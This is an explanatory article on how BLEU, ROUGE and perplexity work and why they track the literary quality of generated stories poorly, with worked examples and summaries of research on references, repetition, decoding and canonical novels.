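# Why BLEU, ROUGE and perplexity fail to measure literary quality in generated fiction

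## What do BLEU, ROUGE and perplexity measure, and what were they built for?

BLEU, ROUGE and perplexity are scores that researchers compute to judge language technology without asking anyone to read the output. BLEU and ROUGE measure how much wording a machine's text shares with a human-written reference text. Perplexity is computed without a reference text. It measures how poorly a language model (a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words) predicts a given text, so a low perplexity means a predictable text. Researchers introduced BLEU in 2002 for machine translation and ROUGE in 2004 for summarisation. Perplexity is older, and speech engineers used it to compare language models.

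Researchers on automatic storytelling later adopted all three. According to the survey *Story Generation from Visual Inputs* (Oliveira, Ribeiro and Martins de Matos, 2024), most of the metrics in that field began in translation or summarisation, with a reference story now replacing the reference translation. Whether such a score is any guide to a story's quality depends on what it counts and what its designers needed it for.

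### Why developers wanted an automatic score

Researchers built BLEU and ROUGE because human evaluation was too slow. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues explained that a team building a translation system at IBM's research laboratory changed its program daily and had to know which changes helped, but a proper human evaluation took weeks or months, and nobody could reuse the labour for the next version. Summarisation researchers had the same problem. Their main shared test was the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a large evaluation sponsored by the US standards institute NIST. In *ROUGE* (2004), Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on that scale would take more than 3,000 hours.

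A formula takes very little computation to run and returns the same result for the same text every time. The designers presented BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) and ROUGE (recall-oriented understudy for gisting evaluation) fairly modestly, as stand-ins for human judges, who remained the primary evaluators.

### BLEU: how much of the output occurs in the reference?

BLEU assumes that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human translation. Papineni and colleagues measured closeness using n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words (a bigram has two). The basic quantity is precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also appear in at least one reference translation.

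Plain precision can give a perfect score to a nonsensical output. If the output is "the the the the the the the" and the reference is "The cat is on the mat", every word of the output occurs in the reference, so precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the counts, crediting a word at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in this reference, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

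The paper's fuller example is a Chinese sentence about the army's obedience to the party, with three human translations as references. A good candidate translation has 18 words, and all but "obeys" appear in at least one reference, so its clipped precision is 17/18 for single words. For bigrams it is 10/17. Extending the count to longer runs gives 7/16 for trigrams and 4/15 for 4-grams. A bad candidate, with phrases such as "hearing the activity guidebook", gets 8/14 for single words, 1/13 for bigrams and zero for longer runs.

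BLEU then combines the four precisions by their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. In an ordinary average, the single-word precision would dominate, because precision falls roughly exponentially as the runs get longer. For the good candidate, the product is about 0.065 and its fourth root about 0.50. The bad candidate scores zero, because a single zero precision makes the whole product zero. Papineni and colleagues acknowledged that this is harsh but expected it to matter very rarely in a test set of reasonable size.

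The remaining piece deals with length. The two-word output "of the" would have perfect precision against the same references. The usual remedy would be to measure recall as well, that is, how much of the reference the output recovers. With several references this backfires, as "I always invariably perpetually do" recovers more of three translators' wordings than "I always do" and is plainly worse. So BLEU multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP. If c is the length of the output and r the length of the closest references, then

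BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ to p₄ are the clipped precisions for runs of one to four words. An output of 80 words against a reference length of 100 has a penalty of e^(−0.25), about 0.78, and loses 22% of its score. Overlong output needs no separate penalty, because the surplus words already lower precision. In practice the formula applies to a whole test set at once: the program adds up the matches over all the sentences before it divides.

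BLEU rests on the assumption that good output resembles a known answer, which was sensible for translation in 2002. The source sentence determines most of what the output has to say, and competent translators of a news item often use the same names, verbs and stock phrases. Where they differ, using several references covers some of the variation, and averaging scores over many sentences offsets more of it. Papineni and colleagues gave the example of a system that writes "East Asian economy" when every reference has "economy of East Asia". That system unfairly loses points on that sentence, but other systems lose points the same way on other sentences, so the losses should cancel over a large test. They stated that scores on individual sentences would often differ from human judgement.

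Their evidence came from about 500 sentences of general news. They compared three commercial translation programs and two human translators, one a native speaker of English and the other a native speaker of neither language. Ten native English speakers rated a random subset of the translations for readability and fluency on a scale from 1 to 5. Ten native Chinese speakers living in the United States rated the same translations with the source sentences in view. None of the twenty raters was a professional translator. The correlation between BLEU and the average ratings was 0.99 for the English group and 0.96 for the Chinese group, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose with BLEU in an exact straight line.

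Those figures are very high, but they rest on only five data points, with a gap between the machines and the humans so wide that almost any sensible measure would have found it. The closer comparisons are more informative. BLEU succeeded with two programs that scored 0.083 and 0.093, since the English group also preferred the second, by about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. The result is less clear for the two human translators, who scored 0.193 and 0.257. The English group also rated them differently, but the bilingual group's ratings did not reliably separate them.

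The scores also have no fixed meaning. The better human translator scored 0.257 against two references and 0.347 against four, with the same translations.

### ROUGE: how much of the reference occurs in the output?

Lin turned the fraction round. ROUGE-N divides the number of matching n-grams by the number of n-grams in the reference, where BLEU divides by the number in the output:

ROUGE-N = n-grams of the reference that the output matches / all n-grams of the reference

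This is recall, and it suits summaries because they typically fail by leaving out something important. A human summary of a news report shows what a careful reader thought worth keeping, and recall estimates how much of that the machine kept. Recall alone would favour a program that copied out the entire article, but DUC prevented this by setting target lengths for the summaries, from about 10 to about 400 words.

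ROUGE-L, another member of the family, finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occur in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. If the subsequence has L words, the reference m and the output n, recall is L/m and precision is L/n. ROUGE-L combines the two with an adjustable weight, and DUC weighted recall so heavily that only L/m counted.

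Lin's example uses the reference "police killed the gunman" and two outputs, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each output shares three of the reference's four words and one of its three bigrams, "the gunman", so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 score them equally. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is three words for the first output and two for the second, giving scores of 0.75 and 0.5. This ranking is correct, but the second output still scores 0.5 even though it has the gunman killing the police. "The gunman police killed", which is scrambled but doesn't make that factual error, gets the same score.

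ROUGE assumes that a good summary covers what human reference summaries contain, much as BLEU assumes that a good translation is close to human translations. Both assumptions were reasonable because the source text limits what a faithful translation or summary can contain. Lin tested ROUGE on three years of DUC data, correlating each system's average ROUGE score with its average human score. For 100-word summaries of single documents in 2002, with 14 systems and 295 summaries judged for each, the correlations ranged from 0.95 to 0.99. For very short, headline-like summaries in 2003, the correlation was 0.96 for ROUGE-1 and 0.97 for ROUGE-L, but only 0.64 for ROUGE-4.

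ROUGE matched human judgments less well on summaries of several documents. On the 100-word task of 2001, with a single reference summary, ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.48 with human judgments and ROUGE-L had one of 0.49. Neither correlation was statistically significant, since with 14 systems it has to exceed 0.532 at the usual 95% level. Removing common function words before counting raised the ROUGE-1 correlation to 0.86, so the result depended heavily on a preprocessing choice.

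The DUC judges compared each summary with a human one, unit by unit, and recorded what percentage of the content overlapped. They did not rate the quality of the writing. Even the best of these numbers therefore shows only that ROUGE agreed closely with people who were measuring overlap with a reference. That was the right test for a tool meant to check content, but it doesn't show how well ROUGE would agree with judges who were assessing something else.

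### Perplexity: how well does a model predict the text?

Perplexity starts from the probability that a language model gives to each word, given the words before it. The negative logarithm of that probability is the word's surprisal: close to zero for a word the model treats as nearly certain, large for one it treats as unlikely. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. For a text of N words x₁ to x_N,

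perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Suppose a model assigns the successive words of a four-word sentence the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their surprisals, in natural logarithms, are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 2.08, which add up to 6.24 and average 1.56. The perplexity is the exponential of that average, about 4.76. Equivalently, the product of the probabilities is 1/512, and the fourth root of 512 is about 4.76. *Perplexity*, a lecture slide from the University of Ottawa, gives the usual interpretation of a perplexity of k as guessing among k equally likely choices at every step. In this example, the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among slightly fewer than five equally likely words.

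Because the average runs over logarithms, a single improbable word can shift the result a long way in a short text. If the last word had a probability of 1/1,024 in place of 1/8, the perplexity of the sentence would be 16. (Current models work with tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words, but the arithmetic is the same.)

Perplexity depends on both a model and a text, and researchers use it either to compare models on the same text or to compare texts under the same model.

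Perplexity is usually used to compare language models on the same human-written text, which the models have not seen in training. The model with the lower perplexity predicts the text better. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (1992), Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues proposed the Brown Corpus, a balanced sample of printed English, as a common benchmark. Their own model needed 1.75 bits per character, a per-character perplexity of about 3.4, and they hoped that others would steadily lower the figure.

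Developers still grade models by perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that competing laboratories should use it to compare their systems, and published OpenAI's internal measurements. Those measurements used program code, not literature. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that the code was held out from training, and KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) identifies it as OpenAI's own source code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the quantity underlying perplexity an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after its initial training. He adds that it describes only the raw model, before the later training that turns it into an assistant.

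The other use of perplexity is to grade a text. The model stays fixed while the texts vary, and a low perplexity counts in a text's favour. University teaching material presents this as an ordinary reason for having language models. *Language models*, course notes from New York University, introduces the probability of a sentence as a measure of its fluency, meaning how likely a native speaker would be to produce it. Choi's University of Texas lecture, *Language Modeling*, lists judging whether a generated sentence is of high quality as one of the applications.

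Perplexity rests on the assumption that good text is probable text. This assumption comes from speech recognition. Frederick Jelinek of Johns Hopkins University described the recogniser's problem as finding, for a stretch of sound A, the word string W that maximises P(A|W) × P(W). P(A|W) expresses how well the sound fits the words, and P(W) how likely the speaker is to say them. "A pair of shoes" and "a pear of shoes" sound alike, so the recogniser has to use P(W) to choose between them. Probability works well here because the speaker has already decided what to say and the recogniser only has to recover it. Most of the wrong candidates are strings that hardly anybody would say.

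A measure that grades models well may still grade texts badly, however, as speech engineers found early on. *Acoustic Sensitive Language Model Perplexity for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2006), a Google paper, treats it as well known that a model's perplexity correlates poorly with the number of words a recogniser gets wrong. The paper's main explanation is that perplexity measures prediction on correct text, whereas a working recogniser has to choose between rival candidates, most of them incorrect. Grading generated stories also involves choosing between candidates. In addition, a story generator usually learns by minimising perplexity. *Open-world Story Generation with Structured Knowledge Enhancement* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the training objective for such systems as the summed surprisal of the target text. If a generator then writes by picking the words it rates most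 probable, its text will almost automatically have low perplexity when the same model scores it.

### Literary quality, and how to test a score against it

Testing whether any of these scores tracks literary quality requires an independent measure of that quality, and there is no agreed one. Here it means the merit that people find in a text as literature, and the evidence comes from several groups. Ordinary readers rate books, and finish or abandon them. Critics write reviews, which may praise a novel for the same difficulty that put readers off. Prize juries choose shortlists and winners, which are good evidence about a few books but no evidence about books that weren't entered. Professional writers tend to judge craft, often line by line. These groups can disagree, so a finding that a score "matches human judgement" means little unless we know who the judges were and what they were asked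 to rate.

Studies of generated stories usually ask raters to judge a list of separate qualities. Yang and Jin (2024) collected these criteria in *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* Some, such as grammatical correctness, relevance to the prompt and coherence, resemble what translation researchers already measured. Character development, interestingness, empathy and surprise have little counterpart in translation research, and Yang and Jin class them as more subjective and open to personal preference. The definitions can be thin by a critic's standards. "Style" in their list means that the manner of writing stays consistent through the story, so a dull story could still meet the criterion.

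Given a set of human ratings, the standard test is a correlation coefficient. Pearson's version, usually written r, takes each story's automatic score x and human rating y, measures how far each lies from its average, and checks whether the deviations go together:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

The correlation r lies between −1 and 1. At 1 the ratings rise in a straight line with the scores, at 0 there is no linear relation, and at −1 the ratings fall in a straight line as the scores rise. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, so if predictable text were better, r would be negative for perplexity. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in the ratings that a straight line through the scores accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9%. Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients also measure how closely scores and ratings agree, but use only their rank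 order.

A correlation also depends heavily on whether each point is a program or a story. System-level correlation compares the programs' averages, while story-level correlation compares individual stories. An automatic score can match readers' averages perfectly and still misrank the stories within each program. Suppose three programs write three stories each. Readers give the first program's stories 1, 2 and 3, the second's 4, 5 and 6, and the third's 7, 8 and 9. An automatic score gives the same stories 3, 2 and 1, then 6, 5 and 4, then 9, 8 and 7. The averages are 2, 5 and 8 on both sides, so the system-level correlation is 1. Over all nine stories, r is still 0.8. But the score ranks each program's stories in reverse order, so anyone who used it to pick the best of a program's three stories would pick the worst every time.

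All the original evidence for BLEU and ROUGE came from average scores for whole systems. Papineni and colleagues compared five averages, and Lin compared at most eighteen. Averages suited their purpose, which was to tell a developer whether this month's program was better than last month's, but a reader, an editor or a prize jury has a single story to judge.

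## Why does comparison with a reference text break down for stories?

BLEU and ROUGE need a human-written reference text, but for a story that text is only one of an enormous number of acceptable ones. Researchers call this the one-to-many problem. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a call to the emergency services to report a break-in. The reference reply is "When was this break-in?" The replies "Was anything stolen?" and "Is anyone hurt or injured?" are just as good, but they share almost no words with the reference.

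A story prompt leaves much more open than a telephone call does. *Learning to Predict Explainable Plots for Neural Story Generation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compares programs that write a five-sentence story from a title. For the title "Martin writes a book", the reference story is about an older man who writes down his life experience and makes a lot of money from it. A story in which Martin never gets past the first chapter would fit the title just as well, but it might share little with the reference except Martin's name and some function words.

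Chen and colleagues also sorted their test stories by title length. All six programs had higher average BLEU scores on longer titles, which the researchers attributed to longer titles giving away more of the story. So BLEU partly measured how much the prompt determined the reference, and in translation the source text determines nearly all of it.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference is "The boy forgave the father who had left him", with case and punctuation ignored. One program writes "The father forgave the boy who had left him" (output A). Another writes "He laid a second plate for the old deserter" (output B). Output A reverses the plot, since the boy is now the one who left. Output B conveys the forgiveness through an image, and many readers would think it the better sentence.

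Output A consists of the same nine words as the reference, so its single-word precision is 9/9. Six of its eight bigrams occur in the reference, all except "father forgave" and "boy who". Two of its seven trigrams match ("who had left" and "had left him"), and so does one of its six 4-grams ("who had left him"). The two sentences are equally long, so there is no brevity penalty:

BLEU = (9/9 × 6/8 × 2/7 × 1/6)^(1/4) ≈ 0.43

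ROUGE-1 is 9/9, a perfect score. The longest common subsequence is "the forgave the who had left him", which has seven words, so ROUGE-L is 7/9, or 0.78.

Output B shares only one word with the reference, "the". Its ROUGE-1 is 1/9, or 0.11, and its BLEU is 0 because no bigrams match. Some implementations smooth BLEU by replacing zero counts with small positive ones, but output B would still score far below output A. Computing BLEU over a whole test set doesn't help either, because output A would add eighteen matching n-grams to the total and output B would add one.

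Several different faults produce this result, and small changes to the sentence separate them.

| Output | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy cursed the father who had left him | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| The boy forgave a father who had left him | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| The father forgave the boy who had left him (A) | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Who had left him forgave the boy the father | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
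| The son pardoned the parent who had deserted him | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| He laid a second plate for the old deserter (B) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

BLEU and ROUGE do not reward paraphrase. "The son pardoned the parent who had deserted him" means much the same as the reference, but the longest run of words they share is "who had", so BLEU is zero. The ROUGE score comes entirely from "the" (twice), "who", "had" and "him". Replacing "pardoned" with "strangled" would change neither score.

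BLEU and ROUGE also ignore how much each word matters to the meaning. Changing "forgave" to "cursed" destroys the point of the sentence, while changing "the father" to "a father" hardly matters, yet ROUGE gives both versions 0.89. BLEU even penalises the harmless change more, only because "the" is the fourth word and belongs to four 4-grams, while "forgave" is the third and belongs to three.

As in Lin's example of the police and the gunman, neither score measures who did what to whom. ROUGE-L penalizes output A's reversed plot only as much as it would penalize two missing words.

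Finally, BLEU never compares anything longer than four words. If a story has five sentences of ten words each, reversing the order of the sentences leaves every match within a sentence intact. Each of the four new joins breaks one bigram, two trigrams and three 4-grams, so the precisions are 50/50, 45/49, 40/48 and 35/47, and the BLEU score is about 0.87. ROUGE-1 stays at 1. ROUGE-L depends on word order across the whole text, so it would drop sharply, to 0.2 if no word occurs in more than one sentence. But it would drop just as sharply if a writer had good reasons to begin with the ending.

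### Scrambled texts with the same score

"Who had left him forgave the boy the father" is gibberish, and its BLEU score is exactly that of output A. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn worked out in 2006, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, how many such scrambled versions an output has. They cut the output wherever two neighbouring words do not form a bigram of the reference. Output A falls into three pieces: "the father", "forgave the boy" and "who had left him". Every matching n-gram lies inside a piece, so rearranging the pieces cannot lose a match. An output of k words with b matching bigrams has k − b pieces, and therefore

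(k − b)! orderings that score at least as well.

Output A has 3!, or 6, such orderings. The paper's example is a machine translation about a prisoner's flight to Miami. It has 18 words and punctuation marks and 10 matching bigrams, which gives 8!, or 40,320, orderings. One of them begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm". Unmatched words can also be replaced with any other unmatched words without lowering the score, so "when" and "taken" could become "black" and "helicopters". Some sentences in a 2005 evaluation run by NIST had more than 10^73 orderings.

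No real system shuffles its output like this, and Callison-Burch and colleagues call the point theoretical. They infer that texts which differ so much cannot all be equally good, so equal BLEU scores do not imply equal quality. The number of orderings shrinks as the output gets closer to the reference, so the problem is smallest for good translations and largest for stories, which are far from their references. By the same formula, a 50-word story that shares ten bigrams with its reference has 40! orderings, or about 8 × 10^47.

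In the 2005 evaluation, human judges ranked one Arabic-to-English entry first, and BLEU ranked it sixth. English speakers had edited that entry's output. One of its sentences had "will not attend" where a reference had "would boycott", and "interfering" for "meddling". The two judges gave this sentence 5 and 4 out of 5 for both fluency and adequacy. They gave 3 and 2 to a rival sentence with about as many matching n-grams. BLEU therefore underrated good writing because it gave no credit for paraphrase, even in news translation, where the wording varies far less than in fiction.

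### How the scores came into story generation

Story researchers adopted these scores anyway. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), a paper on Spanish microfiction, tabulates how earlier projects evaluated their output. BLEU appears as early as 2013, for a system that produced stories and fables. A 2018 project that wrote stories from prompts used perplexity and human evaluation, and a 2021 project on long texts reported both BLEU and perplexity.

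Researchers sometimes justified their choice of metrics very briefly. Chen and colleagues, for example, adopted BLEU, ROUGE-L, perplexity and METEOR (a relative of BLEU that also accepts synonyms and shared word stems) "following existing methods". They added that no automatic metric is perfect, and they had annotators rate 100 stories from each program on each of two datasets for fluency, relevance and coherence.

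Their best program scored 3.70 out of 100 on BLEU for the stories written from titles, or 0.037 on the scale used above, far below the human translators in IBM's original test. Low scores would not matter if they ranked the programs correctly, and on this dataset they nearly did. BLEU put the six programs in the same order as the annotators' overall ratings, except that third and fourth place were swapped. On the other dataset, which contained stories people wrote to accompany photographs, the program BLEU ranked second came fifth in the overall ratings.

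A program called Planned did better than one called Separate on all four automatic scores, but the annotators preferred Separate overall and rated it much higher for coherence (6.15 against 5.37 out of 10). Given the title "Fainting in the store", Planned produced a story in which the narrator "went to the store" four times in five sentences to buy a bag. Separate's story was about a shopper who thinks she has forgotten her wallet and finds it in her pocket. Neither story includes anyone fainting, but Separate's has a plot. One example cannot explain an average over thousands, but this one fits a weakness that Gupta and colleagues describe in dialogue, where comparison with a single reference can favour generic replies made of probable words. "Went to the store" is more likely to appear in a reference story than any phrase particular to one story.

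Purdy, Wang and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Predicting Generated Story Quality with Quantitative Measures* that BLEU presupposes a correct answer known in advance, so it doesn't account for a story that is good and new. A high-scoring story can also be poor if the reference was poor. They also objected that researchers used perplexity to grade the model, not any particular story it had written.

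Purdy and colleagues then asked 500 crowdworkers to rate six-sentence stories, most of which contained deliberate faults. Ratings for interesting language correlated at 0.53 with ratings for overall quality, compared with 0.41 for correct grammar. The same people gave all the ratings, which probably inflates both correlations. Still, n-gram overlap is poorly suited to rewarding interesting language, because unusual phrases are the least likely to occur in the reference.

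Castricato, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Fabula Entropy Indexing*, made the objection more general. Story generation usually aims for a novel story, they argued, but these scores assume that a good story resembles the target or the test data. Wang, Li and Zheng (2020), in *Consistency and Coherency Enhanced Story Generation*, had already rejected BLEU because "we do not aim to generate a specific story", but they kept perplexity as a measure of fluency. If they computed it on human-written test stories, as is usual, much of the objection still applies, because perplexity then measures how well a program predicts particular existing texts.

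### Do researchers still report them?

Several 2025 and 2026 papers on open-ended fiction mention these scores mainly to explain why they need another measure. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) dismisses BLEU and METEOR in one sentence as poorly correlated with human judgements. *SENSE* (2026), which presents a storytelling system, rejects BLEU and ROUGE as measures of surface overlap and uses an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to rate the stories.

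*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey by Liu, Joshi and Dawson, finds that some researchers still compare stories with reference texts. It calls word-overlap metrics a poor fit because no single reference can capture all the levels on which a narrative works, including the events, the way the text arranges them, the narrator's position and the circumstances in which people read it.

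These scores are still used where the task supplies a reference. Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026), in *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, a paper that shares three authors with the survey, report BLEU and ROUGE-L for a task in which a program receives a five-sentence story with one event changed and must rewrite the ending to fit. Each test story has three human-written endings, and the scores compare the output with the closest one.

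In one case, Kimmy is on her way to Paris with her classmates, and the changed event is that the plane crashes and kills everyone on board. A program trained to imitate the human endings repeated the original one, in which the class goes shopping and sees historical sites. The human writers had produced their endings by editing the originals, so a program that copies the original will probably share much of their wording.

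Across 1,871 test stories, the three programs trained by imitation had BLEU scores of 0.79 to 0.81, while three others trained with a reward for narrative structure scored between 0.002 and 0.087. An LLM judge rated every story for logic, rational connection and completeness on a three-point scale, and the researchers used the lowest of the three scores as the overall rating. The average overall rating was 2.21 to 2.32 for the programs trained by imitation, 2.43 to 2.55 for the low-BLEU programs, and 2.81 for the human endings. In a blind comparison of 50 pairs, a reader preferred the low-BLEU program's version 72% of the time.

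This evidence is limited because the stories are tiny, the judge was a language model that agreed only moderately with human annotators, and the one blind reader was among the paper's authors. It also doesn't show that a low BLEU score is a good sign. One of the untrained models had a middling BLEU of 0.57 and the lowest rating of all, 1.94. But the results do show that endings that ignore the plot can get a very high BLEU score, even with three references.

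### Would more references help?

BLEU's designers relied on several references to make up for the limits of a single one. This suits translation, where a few references can cover a fair share of the acceptable wordings.

Even in translation, the benefit of using several references is uncertain. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) tested 22 translation systems and found that BLEU with several references agreed no better with human judgement than BLEU with one. Using paraphrased versions of the human translations as references worked better, improving the ranking of the systems even though the scores fell a long way.

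Callison-Burch and colleagues had identified one possible reason why adding references helps less than expected. BLEU pools the n-grams of all the references, so an output can get credit for both "carry" from one translator and "take" from another, even though both translate the same source word. With more references, BLEU credits more good wordings but also more nonsensical mixtures of them.

Dialogue is closer to fiction, and more references helped there. Gupta and colleagues had crowdworkers write four additional replies for each of 6,740 points in a set of everyday conversations. They scored each output against only the nearest reference, which avoids the pooling problem. Other workers rated 500 replies for appropriateness. With a single reference, the rank correlation between BLEU and these ratings was 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With five references, it rose to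 0.22, and the correlation for ROUGE-L rose from 0.07 to 0.22. These correlations are still weak, and the improvement levelled off at about eight references.

A reply is usually a sentence, and the number of possibilities multiplies with length. If each sentence of a five-sentence story had only ten acceptable wordings, and any could go with any other, there would be 100,000 acceptable versions of that one plot. A different plot would need its own set. Eight or even eighty references would cover a negligible part of this. Wang, Li and Zheng rejected BLEU even though extra references were available for at least some prompts, since their dataset comes from an online forum where several people may answer the same prompt.

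Adding a well-chosen reference achieves little in the forgiveness example. Suppose a second writer thinks of the same image as output B and contributes the reference "He set another place at the table for his father". Output B now matches on "he", "for" and "the", but it still shares no bigram with either reference, so its BLEU score remains 0. Output A's score stays at 0.43 however many references a researcher collects, because a new reference can add matches but never remove them.

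## Is predictable prose better prose?

Predictability is only a partial guide to the quality of prose. Gibberish has a high perplexity, but so does *Finnegans Wake*, and text that repeats itself endlessly has some of the lowest values.

### Length, repetition and punctuation

Some of perplexity's problems are not specific to literature. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) computed the perplexity of 2,786 passages from Wikipedia articles with "good" or "featured" status. They used GPT-2, a pretrained language model (PLM) that OpenAI released in 2019. They assumed all the passages were well written, so a measure of quality should have given them similar scores. Instead, most passages shorter than 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, and longer ones scored much lower.

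Short texts get high perplexity scores because the opening words of any text are hard to predict, and a short text has few later words to offset them. Two sentences about the emperor Nero had perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9 when scored separately, but 60.6 when scored together. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had the same problem with very short stories. One model's entire story was the word "Silence", which had an average surprisal of 6.2, or a perplexity of about 490. They placed the writing prompt before the story to give the scoring model context, and averaged surprisal over the story's tokens only.

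Repetition lowers perplexity. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of every passage once, the average perplexity fell from 412 to 36. Repeating them twelve times brought it down to 4.8. A few extreme passages inflate the average of 412, but a single repetition raised the perplexity of only 2.4% of the passages.

Repetition can lower a story's perplexity without making the story better. Suppose a story has a perplexity of 20, which is an average surprisal of 3.0 nats. If someone pastes a second copy after the first, the model can predict almost every word of the copy, at an average surprisal of perhaps 0.1. The average over both copies is then 1.55, and the perplexity falls to 4.7. Writers also repeat words deliberately, in refrains for example, and perplexity doesn't show whether repetition is deliberate or the result of a program stuck in a loop.

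Punctuation also affects perplexity more than it should. Deleting only the last punctuation mark of each passage raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280, and deleting all of them raised it to 690. The starting average differs here because this test treated very short passages differently. A novelist's stylistic choice to leave out quotation marks would probably raise perplexity in a similar way.

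Researchers can control for most of this by comparing texts of similar length and checking for loops. Wang and colleagues found that perplexity becomes fairly stable in texts longer than about 100 tokens. It is harder to determine whether lower perplexity means better writing once these faults are controlled for.

### What the most probable text looks like

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tested whether a program can write well by searching for the most probable continuation. They had GPT-2 continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens, generating 5,000 passages with each of several methods. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next token at every step. Beam search tracks several partial continuations and looks for the one with the highest overall probability. Pure sampling draws each token at random according to the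 model's probabilities.

| Text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search (16 continuations) | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Beam search produced the text with the lowest perplexity, and that text was plainly the worst. Given an opening about English-speaking unicorns discovered in the Andes, it named the National Autonomous University of Mexico and then repeated the name over and over. Each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable, so a program that maximises probability cannot easily escape the loop.

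Pure sampling failed in the other direction, turning the unicorns into "Bolivian Cavalleros" that say "Lunch, marge." At each step, the model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens. Each has a tiny probability, but together they are likely enough that the model sometimes samples one and makes the passage incoherent.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling as a remedy. The program ranks the possible next tokens, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.95, and draws at random from that set. They argued that generated text should match the perplexity of human text, and nucleus sampling came close. They suspected that people avoid the most probable wording because they avoid stating the obvious, a principle from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation.

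Another reason is that the most probable sequence can be very untypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has about 60 heads. Applying this reasoning to text, *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) proposes that human-like text has a surprisal close to the model's entropy, which is the average surprisal of text drawn at random from the model. It reports that the surprisal of high-quality human and machine text is mostly close to this average.

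Perplexity can still help to filter out incoherent text, as long as nobody tries to minimise it. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowdworkers rated replies on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Likelihood was generally a good proxy for their ratings, except among the most likely replies, which were repetitive or nonsensical. The paper calls this the likelihood trap.

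Matching the perplexity of human text doesn't guarantee human quality either. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) uses human ratings of 300 texts on a scale from 1 to 5. Beam search had the lowest average, 2.00, while human text averaged 3.26. Contrastive search averaged only 2.30, although under some settings a statistical detector could barely tell its output from human writing. Across all 300 texts, the detector's estimate of how likely a text was to be machine-written had almost no correlation with the quality ratings (0.097, not statistically significant).

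### Do admired novels have low perplexity?

Most of these experiments included visibly broken text. Published novels are a different test because nearly all of them are competent. In *Good Books are Complex Matters*, Bizzoni, Feldkamp and colleagues (2024) studied 9,089 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000, chosen largely by how many libraries held them. They marked 618 as canonical because their authors appeared on university syllabuses or in the Norton anthologies, or because Penguin had published the novels as classics. The corpus also included 85 novels by Nobel laureates, 144 novels longlisted for the Pulitzer Prize or the National Book Award, and 228 bestsellers.

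Canonical novels and those by Nobel laureates had the highest perplexity. Bestsellers and novels with an average rating above 3.8 out of 5 on the reader-review site Goodreads were below the corpus average. Whether higher perplexity goes with better writing therefore depends on whether quality is measured by literary prestige or by popularity with readers.

The Goodreads result is the weaker of the two. Bizzoni and colleagues trained a classifier on perplexity together with other features of style and sentiment. It separated canonical from other novels with 75% accuracy, but high-rated from low-rated novels with only 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Average ratings also hide disagreement, since a difficult novel may have a middling average because some readers love it and others hate it. Bizzoni, Nielbo and Feldkamp (2025) found that complex, canon-like novels polarise Goodreads users,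 while mainstream novels get more uniform ratings.

In *Perplexing Canon*, Wu, Feldkamp Moreira and colleagues (2024) examined the same corpus more closely, using a broader definition of the canon that included prize-listed books. They measured perplexity with two versions of GPT-2 and a third model they trained on news articles. Under all three, canonical novels had an average perplexity 22% to 25% higher than the rest. With the news-trained model, the averages were 64 for bestsellers, 68 for non-canonical novels, 73 for prize-listed novels and 85 for novels from the syllabuses, anthologies and classics series. Many authors have several books in the corpus, but the difference remained when the researchers kept only one novel per author.

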